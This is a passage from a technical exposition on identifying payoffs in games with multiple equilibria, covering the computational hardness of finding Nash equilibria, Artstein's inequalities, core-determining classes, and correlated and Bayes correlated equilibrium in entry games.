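Simulation avoids this problem because the computer solves only the games it draws. The number of draws needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on how many shifters or groups there are. For any direction u of length one or less, scores lie between −1 and 1, so the average over 100,000 draws has a standard error of at most 0.0032 in a game of any size.

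Observed shifters add to the computation separately. The two-firm example with eight parameters had 20 combinations of shifter values. If ten firms each had a shifter with four possible values, there would be more than a million combinations.

These numbers multiply. The longer of the two searches described earlier used 200,000 membership tests. With 20 combinations of observed shifters and 100,000 draws for each, the computer may have to solve 400 billion games. At a microsecond per game, which is plausible when a formula gives the equilibria, the search would take less than five days on one processor. At a hundredth of a second per game, it would take about 127 years. Using the same equilibria for every direction u, rejecting a candidate as soon as it fails for one combination, and dividing the work among many processors can all shorten the search, but they don't change how fast the time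 needed to solve a single game grows with its size.

### How hard is it to find one equilibrium?

John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, but his proof gives no efficient way to find one. Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. For a game, the input is the table of payoffs.

The usual theory of hard yes-or-no questions does not fit this problem well, because an equilibrium always exists. In 1991, Christos Papadimitriou introduced a class called PPAD for certain problems that always have a solution. One example uses a network of one-way streets in which each junction has at most one street in and one street out. A driver who starts at a junction with a street out but none in must eventually reach a dead end. The problem is to find a dead end or another starting point. A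 short rule describes the streets, but the network is exponentially large, so driving along the route may take far too long.

A problem in this class is PPAD-complete if an efficient method for solving it would give one for every other problem in the class. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four or more players, and two teams soon extended the result to three players. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, proved that it is PPAD-complete for two players too, although many researchers had hoped that two-player games would be easier. Their proof takes another hard problem, finding a point that a function leaves unchanged, and encodes it in the payoffs of a two-player game, so that any equilibrium of the game reveals such a point. *A Survey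 of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) covers this line of work.

Approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a given amount by deviating, are only slightly easier to find. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, the best efficient method guarantees an error of about 0.31 for two players and 0.5 for three, according to *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper also shows, assuming a conjecture about the difficulty of PPAD problems, that no single error below 1 can be achieved efficiently for every fixed number of players.

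Slower methods can reach smaller errors. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003 that a two-player game with N actions always has an equilibrium with error δ in which each player uses only about (log N)/δ² actions. A computer can search all such strategies in time N^O((log N)/δ²). Golowich (*The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, 2026) proves, again under conjectures about PPAD, that no method can do substantially better as δ shrinks.

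Approximate equilibria would not be enough for an exact test. Suppose one action always pays a player 0.3 more than another. With an allowed error of 0.31, always choosing the worse action counts as approximately optimal, so a test that allowed this error would accept payoffs that the data rule out and would produce only an outer region.

### Finding the highest-scoring equilibrium

The membership test needs more than one equilibrium per draw, because evaluating the support function h(Q_θ, u) requires finding the equilibrium with the highest expected score in direction u. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that problems of this type are NP-hard. One example, noted in *Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium* (2011), is finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

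Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) prove many results of this kind with a single construction in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*. It starts from satisfiability, a standard NP-hard problem. Given a logical formula made of clauses such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false", the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the n variables satisfies every clause. The construction turns the formula into a symmetric two-player game in which each player can choose a literal (a statement that a particular variable is true, or that it is false), a variable, a clause, or a default action f.

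Two players who choose literals get 1 each if the literals don't contradict each other and −2 if they do. If an assignment satisfies the formula, both players can mix evenly over its n literals and earn 1. The other actions prevent the players from doing this with anything else:

- Choosing a variable pays 2 if the opponent plays a literal of some other variable, and 2 − n if it is a literal of the chosen one. This is profitable against an opponent who plays literals but chooses one variable's literals less than 1/n of the time.
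- Choosing a clause pays 2 if the opponent plays a literal that does not satisfy it, and 2 − n if the literal does. This is profitable against an opponent whose assignment leaves the clause unsatisfied.
- Choosing f pays 1 against any other action and 0 against f. It is the better choice for anyone who would otherwise earn less than 1.

The game always has an equilibrium in which both players choose f. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that its only other equilibria are one for each assignment that satisfies the formula. If a method for finding one equilibrium returns the one where both players choose f, the analyst still doesn't know whether any assignment satisfies the formula.

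If the direction u gives one point for every outcome except both players choosing f, the highest score is 1 when some assignment satisfies the formula and 0 when none does. Calculating h(Q_θ, u) therefore solves the satisfiability problem, as does estimating it with an error below one half.

In the café game, a simple rule describes all the equilibria, but finding the best one can still be intractable. Suppose that u gives one point when the friends choose two different cafés on the same street. Some cafés stand on corners and belong to several streets, so two cafés may each share a street with a third but not with each other. If the friends mix evenly over k cafés, every two of which share a street, their expected score is 1 − 1/k. A theorem Pál Turán published in 1941 implies that no equilibrium has a higher expected score than the even mix over the largest such group. Finding the size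 of that group is the clique problem, which is NP-hard for general networks.

Three or more players add another complication. With two players, indifference conditions are linear equations, and rational payoffs always allow a rational equilibrium. With three, each player's expected payoff involves products of the opponents' probabilities. Suppose that a firm earns 1 if it enters a market alone, ½ if it has one rival and −1 if it has two. If each of three firms enters with probability p, they are indifferent when

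(1 − p)² + p(1 − p) − p² = 1 − p − p² = 0,

so p = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. A computer can only approximate this number in decimals. The market has other equilibria with rational probabilities, but Stein and colleagues point to a three-player poker game, analysed by Nash, whose only equilibrium is irrational. For games with more than two players, *On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria* therefore uses a different measure of difficulty. This 2020 work proves that deciding whether a game has an equilibrium with a large total payoff is at least as hard as deciding whether any given system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

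NP-hardness rules out an efficient method only if P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. Aaronson (2026) still calls P ≠ NP a conjecture in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, a November post about proofs of a related algebraic statement. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, by publishing a faster algorithm for satisfiability problems with clauses of limited length. But Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the algorithm is still far from efficient and does not speed up NP problems in general. Deng and colleagues also note that the result does not contradict the conjecture about PPAD that they rely on.

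### Is the membership test itself hard?

The outer part of the test is a concave maximisation, but evaluating the objective even once can require solving an NP-hard problem. This strongly suggests that the test is hard too. It doesn't prove it, because the analyst only needs to know whether the maximum is zero and might be able to find out without calculating any scores.

No proof that the sharp test is hard seems to have appeared in print, but one can infer its hardness from a result that Martin Grötschel, László Lovász and Alexander Schrijver proved in the 1980s. They showed that an efficient test of whether points belong to a convex set leads to an efficient method for maximising linear functions over it, up to small errors. The result requires a known ball that contains the set and a known ball inside it. The café game's set of possible outcome distributions meets these conditions once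 one leaves out the directions in which the distributions never vary. An efficient membership test for that game would therefore solve the clique problem.

Conitzer and Sandholm's game allows a more direct argument, although they do not make it. In a formula with three literals per clause, we replace each variable with three new ones and count the old variable as true when an odd number of the new ones are true. The rewritten formula has at most 64 times as many clauses, so its size is still manageable.

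Each value of an old variable now corresponds to four settings of the new ones:

| Old variable | Settings of the three new variables (T for true, F for false) |
|---|---|
| True | TFF, FTF, FFT, TTT |
| False | FFF, TTF, TFT, FTT |

In both rows, any two of the new variables take each of the four combinations TT, TF, FT and FF exactly once. The rows differ only in the combinations of all three variables, but an outcome of the game shows just two literals, one from each player. So if the players divide their play evenly among the equilibria for all the settings that match one solution of the original formula, the outcome distribution is the same for every solution. The analyst can write down this distribution without knowing whether the formula has a solution.

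Suppose the analyst tests the game's payoffs against this distribution. If the original formula has a solution, the distribution is an average of equilibria, so the payoffs pass. If the formula has no solution, the only equilibrium has both players choosing f, which never happens in the data, so the payoffs fail. The membership test therefore decides whether the formula has a solution, so the test is NP-hard.

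Multiplying all the payoffs by a random number between 1 and 2 meets the conditions of the 2011 theorem by giving the game a continuous shifter, and it leaves the equilibria unchanged. Allowing for small errors does not make the test easier, because when the payoffs fail it, the distance between the data and the model is greater than 1. This example has a single candidate, no observed shifters and the same equilibria for every draw, so all of the difficulty comes from the equilibria.

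### The 2016 criticism

Juba Ziani, Venkat Chandrasekaran and Katrina Ligett argue in *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* that the 2011 method is practical for small games but not for large ones, such as two-player games with many actions. They object that it only tests individual candidates and gives no efficient way to find a member of the consistent set. They also say that the number of groups of shifters can become intractably large, and that computing every equilibrium, as the method requires, may be impractical.

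Beresteanu and colleagues had already acknowledged, in an appendix to the 2011 paper, that the computation needed to find equilibria grows quickly with the number of players and actions, and that their method requires a limited number of players when mixed strategies are possible. But they argued that this difficulty is not specific to their test, because an analyst has to find the equilibria whether the aim is a single answer, an outer region or the sharp set. The sharp test adds only the search over u, whose dimension depends only on the number of outcomes, not on the number of equilibria or draws.

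With mixed strategies, replacing the sharp set with the Ciliberto–Tamer outer region doesn't avoid the main difficulty. The upper bound on an outcome's probability depends on the equilibrium that makes that outcome most likely. In Conitzer and Sandholm's game, the bound for the outcome where both players state that x₁ is true is positive only if some solution of the formula makes x₁ true. Calculating that one bound is therefore also NP-hard.

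But an analyst can compute some outer regions without solving for equilibria. In an entry game with ten firms where a rival's entry can only lower a firm's profit, a firm enters whenever its ε exceeds the total harm that all nine rivals could cause, and stays out whenever its ε is negative. The probabilities of these events give a lower and an upper bound on how often each firm enters, so the analyst needs only 20 probabilities. The bounds may be wide, but they can be calculated for almost any number of firms.

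The objection about groups of shifters is weaker, since simulation avoids having to list the groups. The theorem requires the condition to hold for almost every value of the observed shifters x, and averages over the unobserved shifters ε. Ziani and colleagues also blur this distinction when they write that the condition must hold for almost all realisations of the payoff shifters. In the shop game, no candidate could pass at each ε separately, because both shops are certain to open when ε is 0.3, while in the data they both open in only 65% of towns. The number of optimisation problems therefore grows with the number of observed values of x, whereas the unobserved shifters only affect how many games the computer has to solve for each problem.

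Their point about finding a member of the set is stronger, and the 2011 appendix only partly answers it. Differential evolution worked well in the two-firm examples, but it is not guaranteed to find a member. An analyst could instead start from any candidate θ and adjust it to reduce the distance between the data and the model. But this distance is not generally a convex function of θ, so the search can get stuck at a candidate that no small change improves. The consistent set need not be convex either. In the first numerical example, (−0.6, −0.375) and (−0.375, −0.6) are both consistent, but their midpoint (−0.4875, −0.4875) implies joint entry in 26.3% of markets instead of the observed 25%.

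Ziani and colleagues avoid these problems because their observer sees the equilibrium distribution itself, but an analyst who has only one outcome from each market cannot use their method.

### Hard cases and ordinary games

These hardness results describe how difficulty grows with the size of the game in the worst case, and do not imply that a particular game is difficult. A computer can quickly check all 184,755 support pairs of a ten-by-ten game, and the running time for games of any fixed size has a fixed limit. Conitzer and Sandholm's games also have very specific payoffs that a formula for firms' profits is unlikely to produce. The results for arbitrary payoff tables leave open whether a narrower family, such as entry games in which every rival has the same effect, is easier.

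Typical games can also be easier than the worst ones. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Imre Bárány, Santosh Vempala and Adrian Vetta that a computer can find an equilibrium of a random two-player game efficiently. The randomness of payoff shifters may not help in the same way, because Chen and colleagues show that, unless all PPAD problems have efficient randomised solutions, adding a little random noise to the payoffs does not make every game easy. The test also requires more than finding one equilibrium. In the café game, one is obvious, but the other 2^m − 2 still matter.

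An analyst can compute the equilibria of small games with Gambit, a free program, as Beresteanu and colleagues note. The analyst may also be able to reuse the results with a method that Patrick Bajari, Han Hong and Stephen Ryan developed, which solves a fixed collection of games once and then reweights them for each candidate. According to the 2011 appendix, this can greatly reduce the work when the method's assumptions hold. Bajari, Hong and Ryan's own application had a very large number of players, so they grouped the smaller ones together to leave four. This makes the equilibria computable, but it requires treating many separate firms as if they made a single decision.

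## Which assumptions about behaviour make the test easier?

The membership test is hard in large games mainly because players may randomise independently, which can make the highest-scoring equilibrium very hard to find. An analyst can avoid the problem by assuming, for example, that players never randomise or that they coordinate their actions.

The choice of assumption also affects which payoffs pass. If an assumption allows fewer outcome distributions at every candidate, the consistent set shrinks, and it may exclude the true payoffs if players don't behave as assumed. Allowing more distributions makes that error less likely, but the set grows and becomes less informative.

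### Pure strategies

When players never randomise, finding every equilibrium is easy. A computer goes through the payoff table and checks, for each outcome, whether any player would gain by switching. In a two-player game with 20 actions each, this takes 400 × 38 = 15,200 comparisons, whereas searching for mixed equilibria requires checking about 138 billion pairs of supports.

For each draw of the shifters, the model then predicts a set of outcomes, Y_θ. Zvi Artstein proved a theorem in 1983 that applies directly to such sets. Some selection rule can produce the observed distribution P exactly when

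P(A) ≥ Pr(Y_θ ⊆ A) for every set of outcomes A.

These conditions are now known as Artstein's inequalities. They are necessary because if every equilibrium lies in A, the observed outcome must too. By the theorem, they are also sufficient. Each inequality also gives an upper bound, since a lower bound on the probability of outcomes outside A limits the probability of those inside.

With K outcomes there are 2^K sets A. The empty set and the full set impose no restriction, which leaves 2^K − 2 inequalities for each value of the observed shifters. Galichon and Henry used this result in *Set identification in models with multiple equilibria* to replace the search over selection rules with a finite list of inequalities.

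The general test uses every direction u, while Artstein's inequalities correspond to directions whose entries are all 0 or 1. To see why these are enough, suppose that a market scores 5 points if firm 1 enters alone, 3 if firm 2 does, 1 if both enter and 0 if neither does. One can build these scores in layers:

- 1 point for any entry at all;
- 2 more points if exactly one firm enters;
- 2 more points if that firm is firm 1.

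If the two single-entrant outcomes are both equilibria, the highest score is 5, which is also the total value of the layers that the set of equilibria reaches. This works for any set of pure outcomes. The layers are nested, so the highest-scoring outcome belongs to every layer that any other outcome in the set belongs to. In general, if u₁ ≥ u₂ ≥ … ≥ u_K, then

max over y in S of u_y = u_K + Σₖ (uₖ − uₖ₊₁) · 1[S contains one of the top k outcomes],

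where k runs from 1 to K − 1. The inequality for u is therefore a weighted sum of the inequalities for its layers, and if all of those hold, so does the inequality for u.

The argument fails when players can use mixed strategies, because different equilibria may be best for different layers. In the earlier entry game, the direction (1, 0, 0, −1) ruled out θ = (−1, −1) because the score from the data was 0.257 and the highest score possible under the model was 0.2489. Checking the layers separately would have raised that limit to 0.2588, and the candidate would have passed. Galichon and Henry show that a finite list is also enough when a game with mixed strategies meets a certain regularity condition, but this example implies that the entry game does not meet it.

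Beresteanu and colleagues state the pure-strategy result in the supplement to their 2011 paper, but their proof has a gap. They assume that every flat face of an average of several sets is parallel to a face of the tetrahedron of all distributions (or its equivalent with more outcomes). But the average of the segment between outcomes 1 and 2 and the segment between outcomes 3 and 4 is a parallelogram that is not parallel to any face of the tetrahedron. The conclusion still holds because the layer argument doesn't rely on this assumption.

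### The entry game without mixing

For the candidate θ = (−1, −1), again with standard normal shifters, the four outcomes give 14 inequalities. One requires "neither" to have a probability of at least 0.25, the share of markets where it is the only equilibrium. Another requires the other three outcomes to have a total probability of at least 0.75, so the probability of "neither" must be exactly 0.25. Similarly, the probability of "both" must be exactly 0.0252. The remaining 0.7248 is split between the two outcomes where a single firm enters, and the probability that only firm 1 enters must be between 0.3042 and 0.4207. The 14 inequalities thus reduce to two equalities and a pair of bounds on one probability.

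Ruling out mixing shrinks the consistent set in this game because it removes the mixed equilibrium from each draw and leaves the pure ones. In the data used earlier, neither firm entered in 28.3% of markets. Without mixing, every candidate with negative θ₁ and θ₂ implies that this share is exactly 25%, so all of them fail the test.

A more flexible model might hide the mistake. Suppose those data came from firms with θ₁ = θ₂ = −1.2 that sometimes mix. An analyst who rules out mixing, treats the mean of ε as unknown and assumes that competition hurts both firms equally would get a perfect fit with a mean of −0.08 and θ₁ = θ₂ = −0.91. The analyst would attribute the extra empty markets to low profits and underestimate the effect of competition by about a quarter.

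### Draws with no pure equilibrium

Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. Suppose firm 1 gains from firm 2's presence, but firm 2 loses from firm 1's. If ε₁ is slightly negative and ε₂ slightly positive, firm 1 wants to enter only if firm 2 does, while firm 2 wants to enter only if firm 1 does not. At least one firm would then want to change its decision in each of the four outcomes.

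Beresteanu and colleagues describe two ways to handle such draws. The analyst can assume that the true payoffs always give at least one pure equilibrium. With normally distributed shifters, this excludes every candidate in which θ₁ and θ₂ have opposite signs, before the analyst looks at any data. Alternatively, the analyst can treat all outcomes as possible whenever no pure equilibrium exists. For θ = (0.5, −0.5), this applies to 3.7% of markets, and the selection rule may assign any outcome to them.

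The second approach is more cautious, but under it, ruling out mixing doesn't always shrink the consistent set. A game without a pure equilibrium still has a mixed one, which may allow only one outcome distribution. Allowing any outcome in such a game permits many more distributions, so a candidate that failed the test with mixed strategies could pass once mixing is ruled out.

### Which inequalities are enough?

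A game with three firms gives 254 inequalities, which *Inference on causal and structural parameters using many moment inequalities* (2013) describes as a large number for such a small game. With six firms, there are about 10¹⁹. Many of these inequalities are redundant. A core-determining class is a collection of events whose Artstein inequalities imply all the others.

Galichon and Henry introduced the idea and found small classes for models with a suitable kind of monotonicity. Suppose the outcomes have a natural order, and the predictions for each draw form a range whose two ends both rise with a single shifter. The analyst then only needs to check the probabilities of being at or below each level and at or above it. If these inequalities all hold, matching the lowest observed outcomes with the lowest ranges, and so on upwards, gives a valid selection rule. With ten ordered outcomes, this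 requires 18 inequalities instead of 1,022, and the number grows linearly with the number of outcomes.

Ye Luo and Hai Wang characterised the smallest class for general models in 2018. In *Selecting Inequalities for Sharp Identification in Models with Set-Valued Predictions* (2025), Luo, Ponomarev and Wang describe it more simply and give a much faster way to compute it. Their method starts with a graph that has one row of points for the outcomes and another for groups of draws that have the same equilibria. A line connects each group to each of its equilibria.

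In the two-firm game, the graph has three separate pieces: "neither" with its group, "both" with its group, and the two single-entrant outcomes with the remaining three groups. No selection rule can move probability between pieces, so the total for each piece is fixed, which gives the two equalities above. Luo and colleagues count four conditions in the smallest class for this game, two equalities and two inequalities, while Beresteanu and colleagues use only inequalities and need five.

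Within a connected piece, an event A is redundant in either of two cases:

- A divides into two parts, and no group with all its equilibria in A has equilibria in both parts. The inequality for A is then the sum of the inequalities for the two parts.
- The outcomes outside A divide into two parts, and no group has equilibria in both. The inequality for A then follows from those for two larger events, each of which adds one of the parts to A.

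Luo and colleagues prove that there are no other redundancies. An event A is necessary exactly when two subgraphs are each connected. One consists of the outcomes in A and the groups that lie wholly inside A, and the other consists of the outcomes outside A and every group that contains any of them. The algorithm starts from the sets of equilibria and enlarges them, moving from one necessary event to the next without checking all 2^K sets. It took at most a few seconds for classes with fewer than 1,000 members.

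The class depends on which sets of equilibria can occur, not on their probabilities. An analyst who knows that all firms are rivals therefore needs to compute the class only once, even though the probabilities change with every candidate.

The savings are large, but the number of inequalities can still grow quickly with the size of the game. Luo and colleagues report a smallest class of 15 inequalities for three competing firms, 2,109 for five and about a million for six. The number grows faster in games where firms benefit from one another, because equilibria with different numbers of entrants can coexist and the graph has many more connections. In those games, the smallest class has 14 inequalities for three firms and 23,770 for four, and the algorithm did not finish within a minute for five. In a model of a medical treatment with two options and eight possible results, a formula gives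 64,532 inequalities, and the number roughly quadruples with each additional result.

Assuming that some firms are alike can make the class much smaller. With two types of firm and six firms of each type, the analyst need only record how many of each type enter, which gives 49 outcomes. The smallest class then has 35 inequalities if both types of rival hurt type-2 firms equally, and 344 if type-1 rivals hurt them more. But the assumption requires all firms of a type to have the same payoffs, including the same unobserved shifter. If two large airlines have different costs on a route, the assumption is false and the true payoffs may fail the test.

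For four firms of two types, Beresteanu and colleagues used a simple rule to reduce 512 inequalities to 26. Luo and colleagues later needed only 14. In a numerical example using the 26 inequalities, the consistent intervals were about 63% as wide as those from the Ciliberto–Tamer bounds.

### How much do the omitted inequalities matter?

Analysts who could not use every inequality have often chosen the ones that seemed most informative. Luo and colleagues tested this practice on a model in which one firm decides each year whether to operate. Steven Berry and Giovanni Compiani had used events such as "the firm enters at least once" and "the firm exits at least once". Adding the inequalities for these events to the sharp conditions for two years of data reduced the volume of the region by 26%. The full set of conditions for five years, for which the smallest class has only 94 members, reduced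 it by 97%.

Luo and colleagues also studied three firms that benefit from one another. They drew 14 of the 254 inequalities at random, 15,000 times, and compared the resulting regions with the consistent set, which the smallest class also produces with 14 inequalities. In the median draw, the consistent set was 38% as large as the region from the random inequalities. No one would choose inequalities at random, so this is weaker evidence about actual practice than the comparison with Berry and Compiani, who chose theirs with care.

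### Testing without a list

An analyst who only wants to test a candidate does not need to list the inequalities. Galichon and Henry express the pure-strategy test as a transport problem. Each group of draws supplies its own probability, and each outcome must receive its observed frequency. Each unit of probability sent from a group to one of its equilibria adds zero to the total, and each unit sent to any other outcome adds one. The candidate passes exactly when the smallest possible total is zero, because a plan with a total of zero is a selection rule that reproduces the data.

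The time this takes grows with the number of points in the graph times the number of lines. This product is far smaller than 2^K, so the test can be practical for games whose smallest core-determining class is much too large to list. Henry, Méango and Queyranne (2015) also use combinatorial optimisation to avoid listing the inequalities.

The support-function test also avoids the list of inequalities. In the four-firm example, Beresteanu and colleagues maximised over all directions instead of using the shortcut to 26 inequalities. They got the same region and tested a million candidates in less than a minute. A list is more useful for combining restrictions from many values of an observed variable, or for applying standard statistical methods for inequalities.

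In *A geometric approach to inference in set-identified entry games*, Bontemps and Kumar (2020) use the structure of entry games to find the relevant inequalities without evaluating every possible one. In their model, each additional rival lowers a given firm's profit by the same amount. For a given draw, some firms always enter, some never do, and the rest compete for the remaining places. If four firms compete for two places, there are six equilibria.

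Because all equilibria of a draw have the same number of entrants, the analyst can study each number separately. The possible outcome distributions for that number form a polytope. The analyst finds one of its corners by ranking the outcomes and assuming that the firms always play the highest-ranked equilibrium available. Bontemps and Kumar derive an explicit formula for the support function from this structure. They also use the layer argument. The proof in their supplement cites subadditivity, which gives an inequality in the wrong direction, but the equality they need follows from their own formula. They say the procedure is feasible for any number of players, but the number of outcomes doubles with each additional firm.

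### Pure strategies without a payoff formula

The methods above require a formula for payoffs and a distribution for the unobserved shifters. *An ordinal approach to the empirical analysis of games* (Lazzati, Quah and Shirai, 2023) requires neither. It assumes only that players use pure strategies and that their best responses move in a known direction. In an entry game, for instance, a firm is more willing to enter when its observed conditions improve and less willing when a rival enters.

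The method classifies markets by what the firms would do under each set of observed conditions. With two firms and three sets of conditions, there are 4³ = 64 types of market. A simple rule identifies the types that are compatible with the assumptions. The analyst then solves a linear problem to check whether non-negative weights on these types can reproduce the observed frequencies. The number of types grows exponentially with the number of conditions, but column generation adds types to the calculation only as needed.

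Lazzati and colleagues give an example in which seven types fit the data perfectly but no standard linear payoff formula does. Firm 2 has two observed shifters. The first raises the frequency of joint entry more than the second, so under the linear formula it must have the larger effect on profit. But the second reduces the number of empty markets more, which implies the opposite. An analyst using the formula would reject the data, even though firms with more varied payoffs could have produced them.

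Dropping the formula lets more payoffs pass the test, but the analyst then learns only whether a firm prefers to enter, not by how much. The method also requires the distribution of payoff functions to be the same under all observed conditions. If inherently more profitable firms tend to locate in large cities, the analyst may mistake their higher profitability for an effect of city size.

### Correlated equilibrium

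Allowing players to coordinate also simplifies the test. The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear in the probabilities of the outcomes, so for each draw the set Q_θ is a polytope. Finding the highest score in direction u is then a linear programme:

maximise Σ_y u_y γ(y), where γ is a correlated equilibrium at θ and ε.

For two players with ten actions each, the programme has 100 unknown probabilities and 180 equilibrium inequalities, which is a routine size. The computer no longer has to list equilibria or search through supports. But it still has to work with the whole payoff table, which grows exponentially with the number of players. With 30 firms deciding whether to enter, the programme has more than a billion unknowns.

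Games with many players often have much shorter descriptions than a full payoff table, for instance when each player's payoff depends only on a few neighbours. Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden showed that in many such games a correlated equilibrium is easy to find, but finding one with the highest total payoff is NP-hard. Computing the support function also requires finding the best equilibrium by some measure, so a short description does not guarantee an easy test.

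Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so assuming only correlated equilibrium enlarges the consistent set. If the players in fact play Nash equilibria, the result is an outer region. In an unpublished 2008 paper, Yang proposed using this region because it is easy to compute.

In the middle region of the entry game, the polytope has five corners, which are the three Nash equilibria and two others. With ε₁ = ε₂ = 1 and θ = (−2, −4), at one of the other two the market is empty with probability 3/7, firm 1 enters alone with probability 1/7, and firm 2 enters alone with probability 3/7. Independent mixing cannot produce this combination, in which the market is often empty and each firm sometimes enters alone, but both never enter together.

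As a result, θ = (−1, −1) passes when play can be correlated, although it failed the earlier test. In the middle region, the firms could use the new kind of corner in about 83% of markets and mix independently in about 3%. In the rest of that region's markets, each firm would be equally likely to be the sole entrant.

Beresteanu and colleagues calculated the consistent set for a version of this game with true payoffs θ₁ = −1.15 and θ₂ = −1.40. Under correlated equilibrium, θ₁ could be anywhere from −4.13 to −0.60, and θ₂ from −4.43 to −0.74. The set's area was 23% smaller than with upper bounds alone, and Ciliberto–Tamer-type bounds achieved about a third of that decrease. Both ranges are entirely negative, so the data still show that competition reduces profits, but the ranges are too wide to show by how much.

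Players may not reach a correlated equilibrium. Andrés Aradillas-López and Elie Tamer studied a weaker assumption, level-1 rationality, which requires only that each player's action be a best response to some belief about the opponent. In the middle region of the entry game, each firm can then justify either action, so all four outcomes are possible. Pure strategies are enough to generate every prediction, and the test needs only 14 inequalities. But under this assumption, data of this kind can never rule out very harmful competition. In an example with the same true payoffs, Beresteanu and colleagues could conclude only that θ₁ was below −0.54 and θ₂ below −0.61.

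### Private information

So far, the players have known one another's payoffs. The 2011 supplement also covers games in which each firm sees only its own ε and knows the distribution of its rival's. The two shifters are independent. Each firm then follows a threshold rule and enters if its ε is at least tⱼ. In the entry game, the thresholds satisfy

t₁ = −θ₁[1 − F(t₂)] and t₂ = −θ₂[1 − F(t₁)],

where F is the distribution function of each shifter. Firm 1's threshold equals the harm from competition multiplied by the probability that firm 2 enters.

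The test is simpler here because the thresholds do not depend on the realised values of ε, so the analyst solves the game once for each candidate θ and each value of the observed shifters, instead of once for every draw. With θ = (−1, −1) and standard normal shifters, the only equilibrium has both thresholds at about 0.36, and each firm enters about 36% of the time.

The next table shows what these payoffs predict under the assumptions considered so far.

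| Assumption | Neither firm enters | Both firms enter |
|---|---|---|
| Pure-strategy Nash equilibrium | 25.0% | 2.5% |
| Nash equilibrium, mixing allowed | 25.0–28.4% | 2.5–5.0% |
| Correlated equilibrium | 25.0–28.9% | 2.5–5.5% |
| Level-1 rationality | 25.0–70.8% | 2.5–25.0% |
| Nash equilibrium with private information | 41.0% | 12.9% |

The first four ranges are nested, so each assumption gives a larger consistent set than the one before. By contrast, private information shifts the predictions of complete-information Nash play rather than simply widening or narrowing them, because firms that cannot see each other's profits often both enter, or both stay out, by mistake.

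When there are several threshold equilibria, Beresteanu and colleagues reduce the test to a finite list of inequalities, again using directions with entries of 0 and 1. The model resembles a game with pure strategies, because each equilibrium gives one definite outcome for each pair of ε values. However, the inequalities allow the choice of equilibrium to depend on both firms' private shifters. This is hard to justify, since neither firm sees both shifters, and a firm that knew about the dependence would revise its beliefs about its rival.

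The difference can be large. For θ = (−4, −4), there are three equilibria. In one, each firm enters 21% of the time, and in the other two, one firm enters 43% of the time and the other 4%. Neither firm enters in 63% of markets under the first equilibrium and in 54% under the others. Yet the finite list allows up to 82% of markets to be empty, because the equilibrium can be chosen separately for each pair of ε values to keep both firms out wherever possible. If the choice can depend only on public information, the list gives an outer region. The exact test is then whether the observed distribution is a weighted average of the three equilibrium distributions, which a small linear programme can check.

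An analyst who wrongly assumes private information can find that no payoffs are consistent with the data. In the earlier data, each firm enters 37% of markets, but both enter only 2.6%. Under private information, a firm hurt by competition enters at most half the time. If the choice of equilibrium depends only on public information, entry rates of 37% then imply that both firms enter at least 12% of markets, whatever the values of θ₁ and θ₂.

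### When the analyst does not know what the players know

Firms often know something about their rivals' profits, but an analyst can rarely say exactly what. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris developed a concept, Bayes correlated equilibrium, that doesn't require the analyst to specify it. In such an equilibrium, a mediator sees all the shifters and privately recommends an action to each player. The recommendations may depend on the shifters in any way, as long as no player gains by disobeying, given what that player knows. They proved that these equilibria produce exactly the outcomes that can arise when players have at least the information the analyst assumes.

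The conditions are linear, which makes the test easier. Let ψ(ε) be the probability of a draw and σ(y | ε) the probability that the mediator recommends outcome y. If firm 1 may know nothing about ε beyond its distribution, it will obey a recommendation to enter when

Σ_ε ψ(ε) [σ(1 alone | ε) ε₁ + σ(both | ε)(ε₁ + θ₁)] ≥ 0.

The analyst adds the corresponding conditions for staying out and for firm 2, and requires the average of σ to match the observed frequencies. For any one candidate, these conditions are all linear in σ, so a single linear programme can test it. But the programme has to include every value of the shifters at once, because a player who does not see ε averages over it. Continuous shifters therefore have to be divided into a grid, which becomes very large when many players each have their own shifter.

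Lorenzo Magnolfi and Camilla Roncoroni applied this concept to entry games. *Identification in discrete choice models with imperfect information* (2019) uses the single-player version to study individual decisions. The approach is harder to extend to games that unfold over time because the problem is then no longer convex, as *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games with Unknown Information Structure* (2022) explains.

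Weak assumptions about information can leave the consistent set very large. Koh (2022), in *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games*, narrows it by using the fact that firms can usually see which rivals are in the market. In a Bayes stable equilibrium, the mediator's recommendation is public, and no player wants to change its action after seeing what the others do. For firm 1, the single condition above becomes two:

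Σ_ε ψ(ε) σ(1 alone | ε) ε₁ ≥ 0 and Σ_ε ψ(ε) σ(both | ε)(ε₁ + θ₁) ≥ 0.

Entry must now be worthwhile for each action the rival might take, not only on average. Suppose again that θ = (−1, −1), and that each firm enters whenever its own ε is positive. A firm that enters has an average ε of 0.80 and meets a rival half the time, so it expects to earn 0.30. This behaviour is a Bayes correlated equilibrium. But when a firm sees that its rival has also entered, its expected profit falls to −0.20 and it would rather leave, so the outcome is not stable.

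The Bayes stable conditions are also linear, and their consistent set is never larger than the one from Bayes correlated equilibrium. If the analyst assumes that the firms know all the shifters, Bayes stable equilibrium reduces to pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. If the analyst instead allows that the firms may know nothing, the payoffs θ = (−1, −1) are compatible both with data in which every market is empty and with data in which firm 1 alone enters every market.

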